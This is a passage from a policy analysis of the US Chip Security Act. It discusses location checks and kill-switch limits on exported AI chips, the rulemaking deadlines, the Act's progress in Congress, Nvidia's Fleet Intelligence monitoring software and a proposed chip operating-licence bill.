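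The difference could matter later, when the Secretary may require "enhanced" mechanisms. A Secretary who wanted kill switches could argue that the clause removes only the duty to require them. A chipmaker could reply that Congress would not have named kill switches unless it meant to rule them out. The chipmaker's reading seems closer to what the sponsors intended, but an explicit ban would protect lawful owners better.

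The Act would also leave the government's other enforcement powers intact. The Commerce Department already attaches conditions to export licences, so it might try to require a restricting mechanism that way. Existing law may not allow this, but the Act would not clearly prevent it. The Act's protection against kill switches therefore limits only how the Act itself can be interpreted.

The location-check requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and another clause confirms that the Act does not direct the Secretary to apply it to chips in the United States. An American data center therefore could not break this rule by failing a location check, but it could still receive the code if a manufacturer put the check into the firmware for all its chips. Any bug in the check would then reach American owners too, much as Vodafone Greece received a wiretapping function it had not bought.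 A manufacturer could avoid this by offering the check as separate software.

The Act does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip. This greatly reduces the risk of permanent errors, because manufacturers can fix software with an update. The clause covers only location checks, so other enhanced mechanisms could still require new circuits.

The final rule may require companies to tell the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. In writing this requirement, the Secretary must take into account a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This works like a grace period, but when it ends the company would report the failure and the chip would keep running, so a broken network cable would not cause the owner to lose computing time.

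The text lets the Secretary set the length of this period and gives owners no procedure for disputing a mistaken report. It may also produce more reports than the original bill would have. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the original required a company to report "credible information" that someone had moved a chip or tampered with it. Under the June text, a failure to confirm could alone be enough. If one chip in 1,000 failed each month for technical reasons, a fleet of 100,000 would have 100 failures a month to repair or report, and officials might learn to ignore the reports.

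The Secretary could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. This does not fit the CAIS Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem. A thief who copied the record would learn where valuable chips were, but could not use it to stop the chips from working.

The Secretary must study possible improvements within two years of enactment and repeat the study in each of the next three years. Each study must consider whether the methods examined would slow chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities. The timing is awkward because the first location requirement would already have been in force for up to a year when the first study is completed.

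The required analysis may also leave out the most immediate subject, the location checks already in use. It expressly covers only methods that prevent tampering or "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". The earlier assessment, due before the first requirement takes effect, must consider cost and feasibility and involve cybersecurity experts. Its list of topics does not mention new vulnerabilities, though the Secretary could include them.

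Preventing unauthorised use could also mean requiring an operating licence. The studies are therefore the most likely way for a restricting mechanism to enter the law, and the Act requires someone to assess its risks first. The Secretary must also prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks when developing enhanced requirements, but the Act gives no similar priority to preventing outages.

If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, its main deadlines would be as follows.

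| Step | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Draft rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of enhanced mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require mechanisms from that study | Two years after the study | 31 December 2030, if the study took the full time |

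The original bill allowed only 180 days for its first requirement, according to Transformer. The longer schedule partly addresses the industry's complaint about haste. The Secretary can also waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions are met, including a finding that the requirements are inconsistent with national security.

### Progress in Congress

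The Chip Security Act was ready for a vote of the full House in March 2026. The House passed its version of the defense bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate had not begun to debate its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with legislators but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

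Political support grew that month after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed and briefly resigned. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, for more than a year over suspected smuggling of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

On 4 December 2026, Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last to agree, had given his approval the day before. People familiar with the negotiations said that the three measures had changed very little. Even a small change to the kill-switch clause could matter a great deal, however, because "direct" and "permit" would have very different consequences there. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed an annual defense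 bill every year for half a century.

### What Fleet Intelligence can do to a chip

On 30 November 2026, while the Act was still pending, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement came three days before Huang testified publicly in the Senate. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

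Fleet Intelligence began as a management tool. The customer installs an open-source program on each server. The program collects data such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that on Blackwell and Vera Rubin it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. Nvidia can estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with the company's servers.

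Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch off a GPU or remotely change how it behaves. It is a reporting mechanism designed to fail open, so if Nvidia's cloud service went down, customers would lose information about their chips but the chips would keep working.

Nvidia's monitoring program still adds some risk. It runs on each server, so a faulty update could disrupt the server even without a command to stop the GPU. The cloud service also collects the locations and condition of thousands of valuable machines in one place, which makes it a target for spies and thieves. Customers can inspect the program's code, which should help them find flaws, but they cannot control how well Nvidia protects the data.

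Nvidia could use the information to pressure customers, even though the software cannot stop their chips. Earlier in November it began requiring companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that the software remained voluntary for others and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. A mistaken location could therefore delay a partner's next order of chips, but the chips it already had would keep running.

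Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement begins, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that the software works on a large scale, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that the software catches smugglers. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers sent 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, and the owners of those chips would be the least likely to install the software.

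The same fleet could provide reliability data that governance research lacks. If 100,000 GPUs ran the software for 30 days, they would accumulate the three million chip-days needed to test for a rate below one stoppage per million chip-days. Nvidia would have to record and publish any stoppages the software caused. The result would apply to monitoring software but not to licence checks.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

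Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. In 2025, before the Act was introduced in the House, he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls, according to Reuters. The Act took up only the tracking. He now plans to propose the licensing measure in 2027, when his party will control the House. His bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review.

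Foster's bill is much closer to the proposal that Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy attacked. Their warnings fit the Chip Security Act poorly, but both groups correctly anticipated that some supporters of tracking would also want to disable chips. Supporters of the Act can fairly respond that Congress would have to vote separately on Foster's bill, but the fact that a ping cannot disable a chip no longer answers concerns about licensing.

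Foster has not answered the main questions about outages: whether chips would check their licences only at start-up or also while running, how long any grace period would last, whether chips in the United States would need licences, and who would sign them.
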